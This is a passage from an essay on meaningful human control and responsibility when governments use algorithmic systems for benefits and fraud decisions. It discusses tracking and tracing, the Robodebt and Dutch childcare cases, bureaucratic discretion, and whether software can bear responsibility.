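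A system that works with probabilities can still be under meaningful human control even if it is sometimes wrong, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this material.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the effects. It must also be possible to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness. The system would register any difference in the relevant facts, and its behaviour would change accordingly if people's relevant reasons were different.

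The second is tracing, which develops the idea of ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

The term "tracing" comes from a familiar point about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. The theory extends this from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people. For example, a pilot should check before take-off, or have someone check for her, that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she skips the check and later cannot override a system in time to avoid a collision, we trace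 her responsibility back to that omission. If she did check but an engineer had done his part badly, we trace responsibility back to the engineer.

Van den Hoven calls the pilot's duty a meta-task responsibility because it concerns the conditions for doing the task and is additional to the task. Designers have a matching duty to make the pilot's checks reasonably easy.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) treats the two conditions as matters of degree, so designers can assess how far a system meets each one and try to improve it. This is more practical than a pass-or-fail test for an authority with dozens of systems, none of which is likely to be perfect.

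### A benefit that stops by itself

Suppose a woman receives a monthly income benefit that, by law, depends on what she earned that month. She reports her earnings every month, and the tax authority sends the benefits office her total pay for each quarter. A program divides this total by three and compares the result with each monthly report. If the average is more than €100 above what she reported for a month, the program stops her benefit and sends her a letter.

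Say she earns €900 every month and reports €600. The average is €900, so the gap is €300 and the program stops the payment, as it should. If she had reported €900, the payment would have continued. For people with steady wages, the program tracks what it is supposed to track.

Now suppose she earns €1,800 in January and nothing in February or March, and reports all of this truthfully. Her average is €600 a month, so the program finds €600 that she seems to have hidden for February. If she had reported only €600 for January, concealing €1,200, it would have found nothing wrong with that month. The program fails both halves of Nozick's test because it tracks average pay rather than concealment. Australia and Michigan made essentially this mistake.

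A mistake by the employer causes a different failure. A payroll clerk enters a colleague's wages under the woman's tax number, and the program stops her benefit although her report was correct. Its arithmetic is right, but it responds to the employer's file, which in this case doesn't match her earnings.

Finally, suppose parliament changes the law in July so that claimants no longer count sick pay as income. Claimants now leave sick pay out of their reports. The tax data still include it, and nobody has changed the code, so the program stops the benefits of people who obey the law. Its data are accurate, but its behaviour no longer matches the legal reasons for stopping a payment.

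An ordinary accuracy test could miss all of this. If nine in ten claimants have steady wages and competent employers, the program will be right about most of a random sample. A better test of tracking would be to take real files, change one fact at a time, and check whether the result changes as the law requires.

Whether these are failures of the whole system depends on what happens after the letter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that the "system" includes the people and institutions around the device, so the device need not understand reasons by itself. If the woman can send in her payslips and an official restarts the payment before the rent is due, the program and the official together may track her earnings well enough. They fail to do so if the letter goes to an online account she no longer uses, as often happened in Michigan. A system can also fail to track legal reasons, as in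 Australia, where the department kept averaging even though tribunal members set aside one averaged debt after another.

### When knowledge and responsibility come apart

Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent in their own job and means well. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training or experience, overestimate the weapon, so nobody understands both its limits and their own responsibility for its use.

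The benefit program could easily end up like this. Its programmers know that dividing by three gives the wrong answer for people with irregular pay. They say so in a technical note and assume officials will catch the errors. The officials know they will have to answer for a wrongful stop, but they have never read the note, and they trust the figures because the tax authority supplies them. The people who could have predicted the woman's lost payment are then not the people who would have felt obliged to prevent it.

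Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet the condition just because official procedure requires it of them. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the robustness of its software, the training of its operators and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A senior official who approves a fraud detection system would have about as much to consider. She also has to feel responsible for the outcomes, and relying on computers may weaken that feeling.

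They intend tracing to ensure that somebody in the chain is able and motivated to act before harm occurs, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards. In the benefit example, that person could be a manager who has seen the program fail on irregular wages, can suspend it, and knows that the agency's ombudsman will question her.

### Whose reasons should the system follow?

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but the definition does not specify whose. A system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not respond to its operator's wishes, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers, legislators or policymakers.

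Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to order reasons by how close they are to a system's behaviour, on what they call a proximity scale. Close reasons are simple and usually immediate, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Her plan to get home safely is more distant. Social norms and the reasons a government expresses through its laws are further away still. The distant reasons constrain the nearer ones.

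To show how a designer might use the scale, they offer two rules for a car. The car should respond to a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass this test it should respond to the nearest. For example, if a tired driver wants to drive past the scene of an accident, his car overrides him and pulls over, because the law obliges him to help. They do not insist on this ranking, since a society that valued individual freedom more could give near reasons greater weight.

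In a benefits office, the caseworker's view of a particular claim is closest to the case, the minister's wish to reduce overpayments is further away, and the statute is furthest. The two rules would let the caseworker follow her own judgement until it conflicted with the minister's aim or the law. They are right about the law but give the minister's aims too much weight, because those aims bind officials only within the law. Distance from the case is a poor measure of authority. Many statutes also deliberately leave the decision to the caseworker, for example by letting her continue a payment in cases of hardship. A program that enforced the minister's target against her judgement in such a case would go against the statute too.

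In administration, it is therefore better to let the law set the order. The statute comes first, then the minister's policy within the limits of the statute, then the caseworker's judgement wherever the law gives her discretion. A claimant, such as the woman whose benefit stopped, cannot decide the rules, and wanting more money does not entitle her to it. But her payslips, illness and objections are often facts that the law makes relevant, so the system must be able to take them into account.

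On this scale, more automation can mean more control, even with less human intervention, if it makes the system respond better to the reasons that matter. For example, if parliament wants claimants to have thirty days to reply before a payment is stopped, a program that enforces the wait takes a choice away from a hasty official but carries out parliament's wishes more reliably than she would.

### Control in the service of bad ends

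Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient, because a system under such control may still do wrong. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. They count this as meaningful control because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she is plainly culpable for the unlawful attack.

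Robodebt looks rather like this. It served its sponsors' aim of recovering money, and the senior people who knew of the legal doubts held posts in which the public could fairly expect answers from them. It is debatable whether tracing was satisfied, because someone can know that a scheme is probably unlawful without understanding how often its calculation goes wrong. But it is hard to describe the scheme as out of human control from the time they knew of the doubts.

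The law itself can also set a bad goal. A perfectly accurate program that followed the Dutch recovery rules would have ruined families more consistently.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from. A group of thirteen engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers turned them into four properties in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022). Their examples are automated cars and a hiring system that scores video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicant learns how the system arrived at a score. The hiring system resembles a government risk score, and the properties apply to the benefit program without much difficulty.

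| Property | What it requires | In the benefit program |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain of use | Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it within those limits | The agency excludes people with irregular pay, and suspends the program when the law changes until someone has updated it |
| Compatible representations | People and system work with matching pictures of the task, the setting and each other's limits | "Income" means pay earned in the month, both in the code and to the caseworker |
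| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Nobody carries more responsibility than they have authority for, or more authority than they have the ability to use | The official who answers for a stopped payment can see the payslips and restart the payment |
| Explicit links to people who know they are responsible | Records connect what the system does to particular human decisions about design, use and policy | A log shows who chose quarterly data, who set the €100 limit and who approved stopping payments before a reply |

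The first property adapts a term from the car industry, where an "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. A hammer, for example, can drive nails or injure people, but only driving nails is an acceptable use. They expect the boundary to stay blurred because people disagree about morality and not everything relevant can be measured, so they want people to decide when the system may depart from its limits and whether to use it at all.

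The second property matters a great deal when two authorities share data. A tax office and a benefits office can both use the word "income" correctly while meaning pay over different periods. In the hiring example, the employer, the candidates and the system may all use different definitions of "competence".

The third is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who merely signs the hiring system's recommendations has final authority but has not engaged with the candidates, so she cannot use that authority well. Public agencies can fail to meet either requirement. A helpline worker may see that a payment stopped in error but have no power to restart it, while her supervisor has that power but never sees the file.

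The fourth property requires more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Someone must still have the right understanding, but an inspector must also be able to find the link between that person's decisions and the system's actions. The extra requirement seems justified for public bodies, since staff change jobs and an inquiry may begin years later. The group developed the properties through structured discussion, so they are a reasoned proposal, and agencies do not yet know whether systems built this way harm fewer people.

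### Many meanings and several purposes

Critics have raised several objections to the theory, including to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, observes that interpretations have diverged as more fields have adopted the phrase. Each of its three words can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" can describe the control, the people qualified to exercise it, or the parts of life that people should not hand over to machines. The "human" might be the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government. "Control" might be over a system's outputs, its training data, or whether anyone uses it at all.

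These readings can conflict. The benefits agency could truthfully claim human control because a supervisor can restart any payment, even though claimants have no control and parliament never discussed the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly resolve this by settling on one meaning, the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. An agency that uses the phrase should say whether it means this kind of control.

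*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) argues that people should first say what they want human control for. It distinguishes five purposes, and the right place for the human depends on which one applies.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, the agency should use evidence to place officials where they reduce errors and leave them out where they only add new ones. If the purpose is responsibility, the agency has more freedom about where to place the person, as long as the assignment is clear and that person knows enough to form a justified view of the system. A concern for dignity might require a human to make the final decision to take away someone's income, even if a program would make fewer mistakes. Democratic engagement and consent call for giving claimants enough information to challenge the result. If the purpose is institutional stability,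 the point may be only to make it look as if someone is in control, so that the public trusts the institution.

Davidovic does not say whether that last purpose is good. In government it is dangerous, because a reviewer who is there to reassure people can hide the fact that nobody is really checking. Her wider point also shows a limit of the 2018 theory, since tracking and tracing are mainly about responsibility and, to some extent, safety. A benefit system could satisfy both conditions and still give claimants no say, so an authority that cares about consent needs other safeguards.

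### Two kinds of reason

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wants to stay dry and wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

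Writers on meaningful human control often describe tracking in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory's origins rule this out. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. She still lacks control, because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

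In government the difference can be large. Suppose a minister believes that most gaps between reported income and tax data are fraud and wants the money back, but most of the gaps actually come from irregular pay. A program that follows the minister's intentions will stop the payments, while one that follows the normative reasons will not. On the first reading, a system could count as well controlled because it reproduced the minister's mistake.

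This also casts doubt on the verdict about the commander. Her weapon responds to her motives, but the normative reasons were against the attack. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and meaningful control is harder to use for bad ends than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow.

Veluwenkamp adds a second problem, which arises on moral theories that treat all moral reasons as agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism. On these theories, if the fact that something would increase happiness is a reason for one person to do it, it is equally a reason for everyone else. The reasons a system tracks then belong to nobody in particular, so they cannot show whether the designer or the operator is responsible for what it does.

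He describes three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but many moral philosophers would disagree with them. They could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing alone, which he finds most plausible.

That solution suits public administration well because it separates whether a benefit program responds properly to law and fact from who must answer for it. Robodebt, for example, failed to track the law and the facts about people's earnings, yet one can still trace it to people who knew enough to stop it.

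### When the reasons do not settle the matter

The tracking and tracing conditions both depend on reasons, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favour one option. A person may weigh everything and be left with two options, neither rationally preferable to the other. He argues that this makes both conditions harder to meet.

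Suppose the woman disputes the tax figures, and finding out who is right will take six weeks. Continuing the payment risks public money that the agency may never recover, and stopping it risks her home. If the law permits both, neither is the single correct output, so a tester cannot tell from the program's choice whether it tracks the relevant reasons. It is also unclear what the person responsible for the decision should have understood, since no fact about the system would have settled what to do.

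Despite this difficulty, part of the theory still holds. A tester can still check that the program never does what the reasons clearly rule out, such as stopping a payment without notice. In the remaining cases, someone has to choose and can be answerable for the choice. Parliament or the minister could publish a rule that payments continue during a dispute, or the agency could send these cases to an official with discretion. The worst solution is for a programmer to decide these cases through a default setting that nobody else knows about.

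### Thermostats and risk scores

Wood, who writes about weapons but means the argument to apply more widely, denies that control requires tracking. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit, and a cold room could make him ill. That is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood argues that he would still be in control of the thermostat, even if he failed his colleague by forgetting to change the setting.

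Wood thinks the important thing is who sets the rules. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people decide what rules a machine will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. People can control a machine through the policy loop even if nobody supervises the firing loop. To do so, they need to know the machine's limits, foresee roughly what it will do, and restrict when and where it operates. A system used this way is "will-extending", because it carries out what people have decided.

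Other systems are "will-offloading", meaning that people hand their judgement over to them. Wood's standard example is software that advises a human decision-maker. She sees the recommendation first, and it frames everything she thinks afterwards. If she simply defers to it, he argues, she no longer controls anything, even though she formally makes every decision.

This reverses a common assumption about government, that a system is safer if an official makes the final decision. By Wood's standard, a fully automatic calculator that applies a clear rule, and whose owners know when it goes wrong, may be under better control than a tool that shows a caseworker a risk score of 83. He accepts that software design and user training make a difference, and that some advisory systems improve people's judgement. It takes experiments to find out how far officials defer to such systems.

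Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply to the thermostat example that, on their broad definition, the system includes the owner. The whole system then tracks the moral reason when the owner remembers the visitor and turns up the heating, and fails to track it when he forgets. Wood can answer that this only redescribes the owner's negligence. The disagreement is then partly about whether "control" means being able to direct a thing or directing it in response to good reasons.

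For a public authority, the second sense matters more. Wood assumes that the people who deploy a system act in good faith and try to obey the law, and Robodebt shows what can happen when some of them do not. The scheme did what ministers and senior officials wanted quite effectively. That helps identify who was to blame, but the people who received the debts needed a calculation that responded to what they had earned.

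Wood's distinction is most useful as a check on tracing, because it helps establish whether anyone exercised judgement, and when. The officials who review Universal Credit advances never see the model's rating, so they cannot defer to it. Someone else in the department chose the threshold that determines which requests they review, and an inquiry into control would have to start with that choice.

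## How is agency divided between officials and systems, and can a system be responsible?

Whoever sets the threshold in a fraud model makes a choice that caseworkers used to make one claim at a time. Scholars of public administration noticed this shift from caseworkers to designers long before governments began using machine learning. A separate question is whether a system that takes over part of a decision can also take over part of the responsibility for it.

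### From street level to system level

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. He argued that their daily decisions in effect become public policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers displaced these officials in two large Dutch operations, student grants and traffic fines.

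In the early 1960s, when a shopkeeper's daughter applied for a student grant, an official had to judge whether she was gifted enough and poor enough. If her father kept bad accounts, the official estimated his income. The official might phone her dean about her progress, or give her less than he would give a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In a street-level bureaucracy like this one, officials could learn a lot about an applicant and use that knowledge well or badly.

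The grants department began to install computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, and those required standard information, so each step the department automated pushed it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision on an application like the daughter's, and an official pressed a button to accept it. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff only typed in her form and the computer decided. A person looked at her case only if she objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

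From about 1996 the agency began to do without typists as well. In the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis saw emerging, the applicant enters her own details and the software retrieves her father's income from the tax authority. The remaining staff design, maintain or manage the system, or handle questions and objections.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
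| Who handles the daughter's application | An official who may know her | A computer, with staff to enter her form | A computer alone, unless she objects |
| How the agency establishes her father's income | The official estimates it | Staff enter a figure in a fixed category | The software takes it from tax records |
| Who matters most in the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |
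| Discretion in the individual case | Ample | Little | None |

The change removed some injustices. Software with no field for sewing cannot cut a girl's grant because she sews. But the change also excluded facts that ought to count. A Dutch driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing could once persuade a prosecutor to reduce the fine. In 1990 a new law replaced individual judgement with fixed penalties, and a missing sign no longer made a difference.

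Discretion passed from officials to designers, who have to decide what "income" means, how to make a vague term precise and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule can affect every student it applies to, rather than only the cases one official handles.

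The middle stage may be the worst. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 which found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them, and that most errors occurred when the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. A caseworker using a risk score is in a similar position, because the score covers only part of what she has to decide.

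Their account fits agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Machine learning also complicates the account, because no designer writes the whole rule. The Dutch childcare model learned from officials' past decisions, so it incorporated some of the earlier caseworkers' discretion, including their mistakes.

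### When an official has no reasons of her own

In 1998, Van den Hoven argued that an official may be unable to justify overruling a system. The argument starts from epistemic dependence. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert if she has good reason to trust the expert's claim but cannot assess it herself. Most people depend on physicists in this way for claims about relativity.

Van den Hoven also describes the official's workplace, and *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out his description. The official cannot follow what the computers are doing and has to decide quickly, without outside help. The system may contain errors, and she cannot question it as she might question a human expert. Van den Hoven calls such a workplace an artificial epistemic niche.

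An official who depends on the system in such a workplace has no "system independent reasons" to overrule it, in van den Hoven's phrase, which Sattlegger and colleagues quote. His *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes the danger that users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". They can reach conclusions they could not have reached alone, but can no longer think for themselves about what is right and account for it to others. He concluded that such a person is not morally responsible for a disaster that the system's error leads her to cause.

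Rooksby finds this too strong. Such dependence is common, since people rely on mechanics and builders whose work they cannot check, and nobody thinks this destroys their autonomy. A system also does not force its users to believe it. An air traffic controller may see an aircraft heading for a runway that the computer reports as clear. She may accept the computer's report because it is usually more reliable than she is, while still believing what she sees. If an accident follows, she can argue that it was rational to defer, and others can ask whether it was.

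Rooksby also points out that an official can be bound to accept information and still be free to choose how she responds to it. French police once shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. They may have had no way to discover the error, but the record didn't require them to shoot.

This last objection matters most in a benefits office. Even if a caseworker has to accept that a claim scores 83, she can often choose between telephoning the claimant, asking for payslips and stopping payment. Van den Hoven's argument still holds for an official who has neither evidence of her own nor the time to get it. It also explains why doubt alone may not lead an official to override a score, since she can cite the score if she follows it but has to find her own reason to depart from it. The experiments on automation bias address how often officials defer in practice.

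### The indifferent bureaucrat

Officials who have discretion use it in different ways. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes three extreme types: the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. If a form arrived late, an indifferent official would apply the penalty, an enforcer might suspect cheating, and a caregiver might call to find out what was wrong.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI in public administration is often more like a street-level bureaucrat than a neutral tool or a policymaker. It often resembles an indifferent bureaucrat. If such a system replaces many officials, the moral dispositions in an agency can become too similar.

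Suppose ten of an agency's hundred caseworkers wrongly treat maternity leave as a refusal to work. If the agency divides cases evenly, about one in ten claimants on maternity leave loses her benefit, and a colleague or a tribunal may notice that women in similar circumstances got different results. If the agency replaces all hundred caseworkers with a program that makes the same mistake, every claimant on maternity leave loses her benefit, and comparing their cases won't reveal the mistake.

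Schmitz and Bryson (2025) share the worry in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, but they object to imagining an AI system as a crowd of identical officials, because that treats it too much like a person. They see the danger in having fewer people, with less varied convictions and less freedom to act on them. An agency in that state loses knowledge, copes badly with crises and may be less able to resist an extreme policy. They also suspect that calling a system "indifferent" is too generous, since it may favour the interests of the company that provides it.

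Uniformity can help claimants, as it would have helped the girl who could sew. Caregivers and enforcers treat similar cases differently, and claimants do not choose which kind of official they get. An agency can apply one rule to everybody and still keep enough experienced staff to notice when the rule produces an absurd result.

### Delegating to an agent without interests

In political science, principal-agent theory describes how a principal, such as a minister, delegates a task to an agent, such as a government agency, that usually knows more about the work and may have aims of its own. The principal uses monitoring, rewards and penalties to keep control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies this theory to government AI. An AI system has no self-interest, but biased data or a poorly defined objective can lead it away from what the government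 wanted, much as self-interest can with an agency.

A government that uses AI to make decisions may face three difficulties. It may be unable to assess how the system reaches its results, and citizens may have no effective way to contest them. It may also come to depend on the system. A department that lets its experienced caseworkers go may be unable to take the work back if the system performs badly or voters turn against it. Reviewing individual decisions would not reveal this loss of control, because each decision may be correct even as the department loses the ability to manage without the system.

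To test public reactions, Wuttke and colleagues had 1,198 people in Britain read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail work done either by officials or by AI. Every AI version mentioned benefits such as efficiency, and some added a warning about one of the three difficulties. When people read only about the benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But their sense of losing control was also 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. The warnings had a much larger effect. The sense of losing control averaged 4.14 for human officials and 5.43 for AI with a warning about dependency, and trust fell below its level for human officials.

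The experiment measured how people felt after reading a warning, so it cannot show how much control governments have lost. But it suggests that early satisfaction with a fast service may fade once people learn what they gave up for it. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success".

Principal–agent theory is less helpful about what a government should do when a system goes wrong. Its usual answer is to reward or punish the agent, but it is far from obvious that anyone can punish software.

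### Could a system be a moral agent?

According to Brey (2014), philosophers' definitions of a moral agent tend to emphasise that moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that they are expected to keep to moral standards, and that they are responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a much less demanding notion of agency, which requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. They call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the features of the system an observer chooses to consider. For example, a fraud model may apply fixed rules from one month to the next, but it looks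 more like an agent if an observer counts its automatic retraining on new cases as part of the system, because the rules then change.

People judge such an agent morally by setting a threshold on what they can observe, without needing to know its intentions. For a benefits system, the threshold might be that it never stops a payment before the claimant has had fourteen days to reply. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

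Floridi and Sanders hold that a system can be accountable without being responsible. If it does wrong, people can monitor, modify, disconnect or delete it. This is sensible, since an agency should switch off a harmful program without waiting for a theory of its mind. But being accountable in this sense involves much less than being answerable. When an agency deletes a program, a person still has to explain to the claimants why the program stopped their money.

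In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) uses organisations as a model for AI systems. A company or a government agency is not human, yet it pursues goals and changes the social world, and many people hold it responsible in its own right. List tentatively argues that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He asks, among other things, whether they could reason about what they ought to do. He does not make responsibility depend on consciousness, although he thinks conscious machines, which he regards as very hypothetical, might have a claim to a stronger moral status.

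The comparison fits the agency better than its software. Michigan's unemployment agency could appear in court, change its procedures and refund money, and the state paid the settlement. The agency's software, MiDAS, could do none of these things. A legislature could attach a compensation fund to a system, but people would have to pay into it.

List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or if someone has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first option demands too much of current technology, since a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that a liability agreement is plausible only if the group taking on the liability can be held responsible on independent grounds. Such grounds usually exist in government, because the authority chose to use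 the system and exercises public power through it. A claimant can then hold the authority responsible whether or not the software is an agent.

On the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's relational view, an entity's moral status depends more on how people perceive it and live with it than on its inner properties. The view mainly concerns what people owe to machines, but one could extend it to what machines owe to people. A system would then be a responsible colleague if claimants and officials came to treat it as one.

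Schmitz and Bryson accept that people attribute moral status to machines, especially machines with human-like features or emotions. They think this is a reason for caution, because companies can design and advertise products to encourage it. A benefits chatbot with a friendly name might apologise for a wrongful refusal so convincingly that the claimant forgives it. She would still be without her money, and the manager who approved the chatbot would avoid a complaint.

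### Why punishment does not work on software

Schmitz and Bryson base their argument against machine responsibility on what a bureaucracy needs from its members. In the ideal described by the sociologist Max Weber, officials set aside their personal convictions and carry out lawful orders predictably. In return, they get secure careers and bear little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain depends on discipline. An official who abuses her position can lose her job, her rank or her freedom, and no manager can make her indifferent to those losses.

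A developer can train a system to avoid whatever lowers a numerical reward, so in a sense it responds to penalties. But the developer, the operator or an attacker can also remove that response, or delete the system's record of any penalty. A system can also be copied. If a ministry banned a fraud model for a year because it had accused thousands of innocent people, the supplier could install a copy under another name the same afternoon, and it would be unclear what the ban had punished. Schmitz and Bryson say that deleting a program no more attributes responsibility to it than swatting a fly does to the fly.

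They do not think a system with permanent motives would solve the problem. Officials can keep one another in check partly because they have roughly equal powers and similar needs, but an operator can quickly scale up a digital system or change its behaviour.

Schmitz and Bryson assume that the purpose of responsibility is to maintain or improve society. Someone who thinks it is about what wrongdoers deserve need not accept their test. An official who makes a cruel decision on her last day before retirement deserves blame even if it is too late to sanction her, so blame is not only a way to deter people.

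Editing a system is often better than punishing it, because editing corrects the fault directly, but it still depends on people. Somebody at the authority or the supplier has to decide what counts as a fault and when to correct it, look for the error, choose a remedy and check that it worked. The same test also raises a problem for sanctions on public bodies. The Dutch regulator's fine came out of public funds, and it could deter officials only if somebody in the tax authority or the ministry cared about it.

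### AI as part of the institution

Schmitz and Bryson propose classing AI with the other structures of a bureaucracy, such as its procedures, hierarchies and records, rather than as a tool or as something that can bear responsibility. They find "tool" inadequate because a tool has a definite purpose and a person applies it to a problem, whereas newer AI systems serve many purposes and can carry out long chains of steps. Bureaucratic structures shape what officials can do, and an official may cite a procedure to justify a decision, but nobody holds the procedure responsible. Schmitz and Bryson describe AI systems as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the institution, which give it more power to act while officials and ultimately voters decide its direction.

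When people lose sight of this, the result may be what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. It is an ethics sink if people fail to notice it because they wrongly hold something else responsible. Suppose a minister tells parliament that "the algorithm made a mistake" and parliament accepts this. Nobody then asks who chose the algorithm's data or ignored the complaints. Schmitz and Bryson hold that ethics sinks come from choices about technology and organisation, so a government can avoid them. They propose three rules for doing so.

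The first rule is to keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. Whoever bears responsibility must have the power to choose and must face consequences for the outcome. An official who will lose her job over a bad outcome but has no power to change it meets only the second condition. The rule also covers suppliers and consultants, who must each be under the authority of somebody who ultimately answers to the public.

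The second is to ensure that people can check whether a system's outputs are correct and appropriate for the context in which they use them. The authority does not need absolute certainty, but it should specify in advance how much certainty it needs.

The third is to introduce AI only where it harms neither of a bureaucracy's two purposes, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy means that officials faithfully carry out the laws that elected representatives pass, and stewardship means that they preserve the state's ability to serve the public over the long term. These can conflict. For example, a central system might let a new government change every benefit decision overnight, which makes the administration more responsive but leaves little time to object to abuses. Dependence on a single supplier also endangers stewardship, since the supplier may go bankrupt or use its position to extract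 money. Schmitz and Bryson think most agencies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

*How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied*, a 2026 chapter, criticises the picture of administration behind many such plans. It argues that governments expect AI to improve their work because they imagine a bureaucracy as a machine run by procedures, in which the quality of officials' minds does not matter. It blames this attitude for a culture of irresponsibility in the Dutch childcare scandal, and holds that responsible use of AI requires democratic conditions and "highly cultivated administrators". Schmitz and Bryson can accept part of this, since stewardship in their sense depends on officials with different moral views. But they place great weight on design, and even a design that gives officials the authority to question a result cannot make them care enough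 to do it.

### Can anyone check a fraud score?

The second rule depends on the claim that people can check what a system produces without understanding how it works. Schmitz and Bryson call this functional evaluation. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents. An official may not know how it found them, but she can read the documents and check whether it was right. Managers supervise human staff in a similar way, without knowing what goes on in their heads. Schmitz and Bryson say such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy, on the loose assumption that people can read both the laws that go in and the results that come out.

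A fraud score is harder to check. Suppose a claim for housing support scores 83, and the developers say that 60 per cent of claims scoring above 80 are fraudulent. The caseworker must decide this afternoon whether to hold back the rent, but finding out whether the claimant is lying may take months. Even if the claimant turns out to be honest, that does not prove the score wrong, because the developers expected 40 per cent of such claims to be honest.

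Somebody therefore has to check the scores over many cases. Suppose the true rate of fraud among claims scoring above 80 is only 40 per cent, not the developers' 60. If the caseworker eventually learns the truth about ten of these claims, she should expect about four frauds instead of six. But even if the developers were right, she would find four or fewer about one time in six by chance, so she can conclude very little. An analyst with 200 such claims should find about 80 frauds instead of 120. Chance could hardly explain that gap, so the department can discover an error that the caseworker would probably miss.

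The analyst also needs to know which claims were really fraudulent, and administrative records may not show this. Suppose officials stopped 120 of the 200 benefits, 40 of them because honest claimants had not sent in a document. If the analyst counts every stopped benefit as fraud, the result is the 60 per cent that the developers promised. The Dutch records had this weakness, because officials sometimes wrongly corrected benefits when papers were missing. An analyst who looks only at high-scoring claims will also learn nothing about fraud among the rest. A random control group, such as the one the Department for Work and Pensions uses, helps with that, but only as far as staff judge its claims correctly.

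So the claim that functional evaluation is "always feasible" is too strong. A department can evaluate a fraud score this way if it follows up enough cases and establishes the truth independently of the score, but the results come too late for the first claimants. The head of the fraud unit can fairly be asked to answer for an error rate she had the means to measure, but it would be unfair to blame the caseworker merely for failing to see that one score was misleading.

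She can check other things on the day, namely whether the income on file matches the payslips and whether the law lets her hold back rent on suspicion alone. An authority that wants to follow the second rule should therefore use the score only as a reason to look at a claim, and base any finding of fraud on evidence the caseworker can examine.

### What AI agents change

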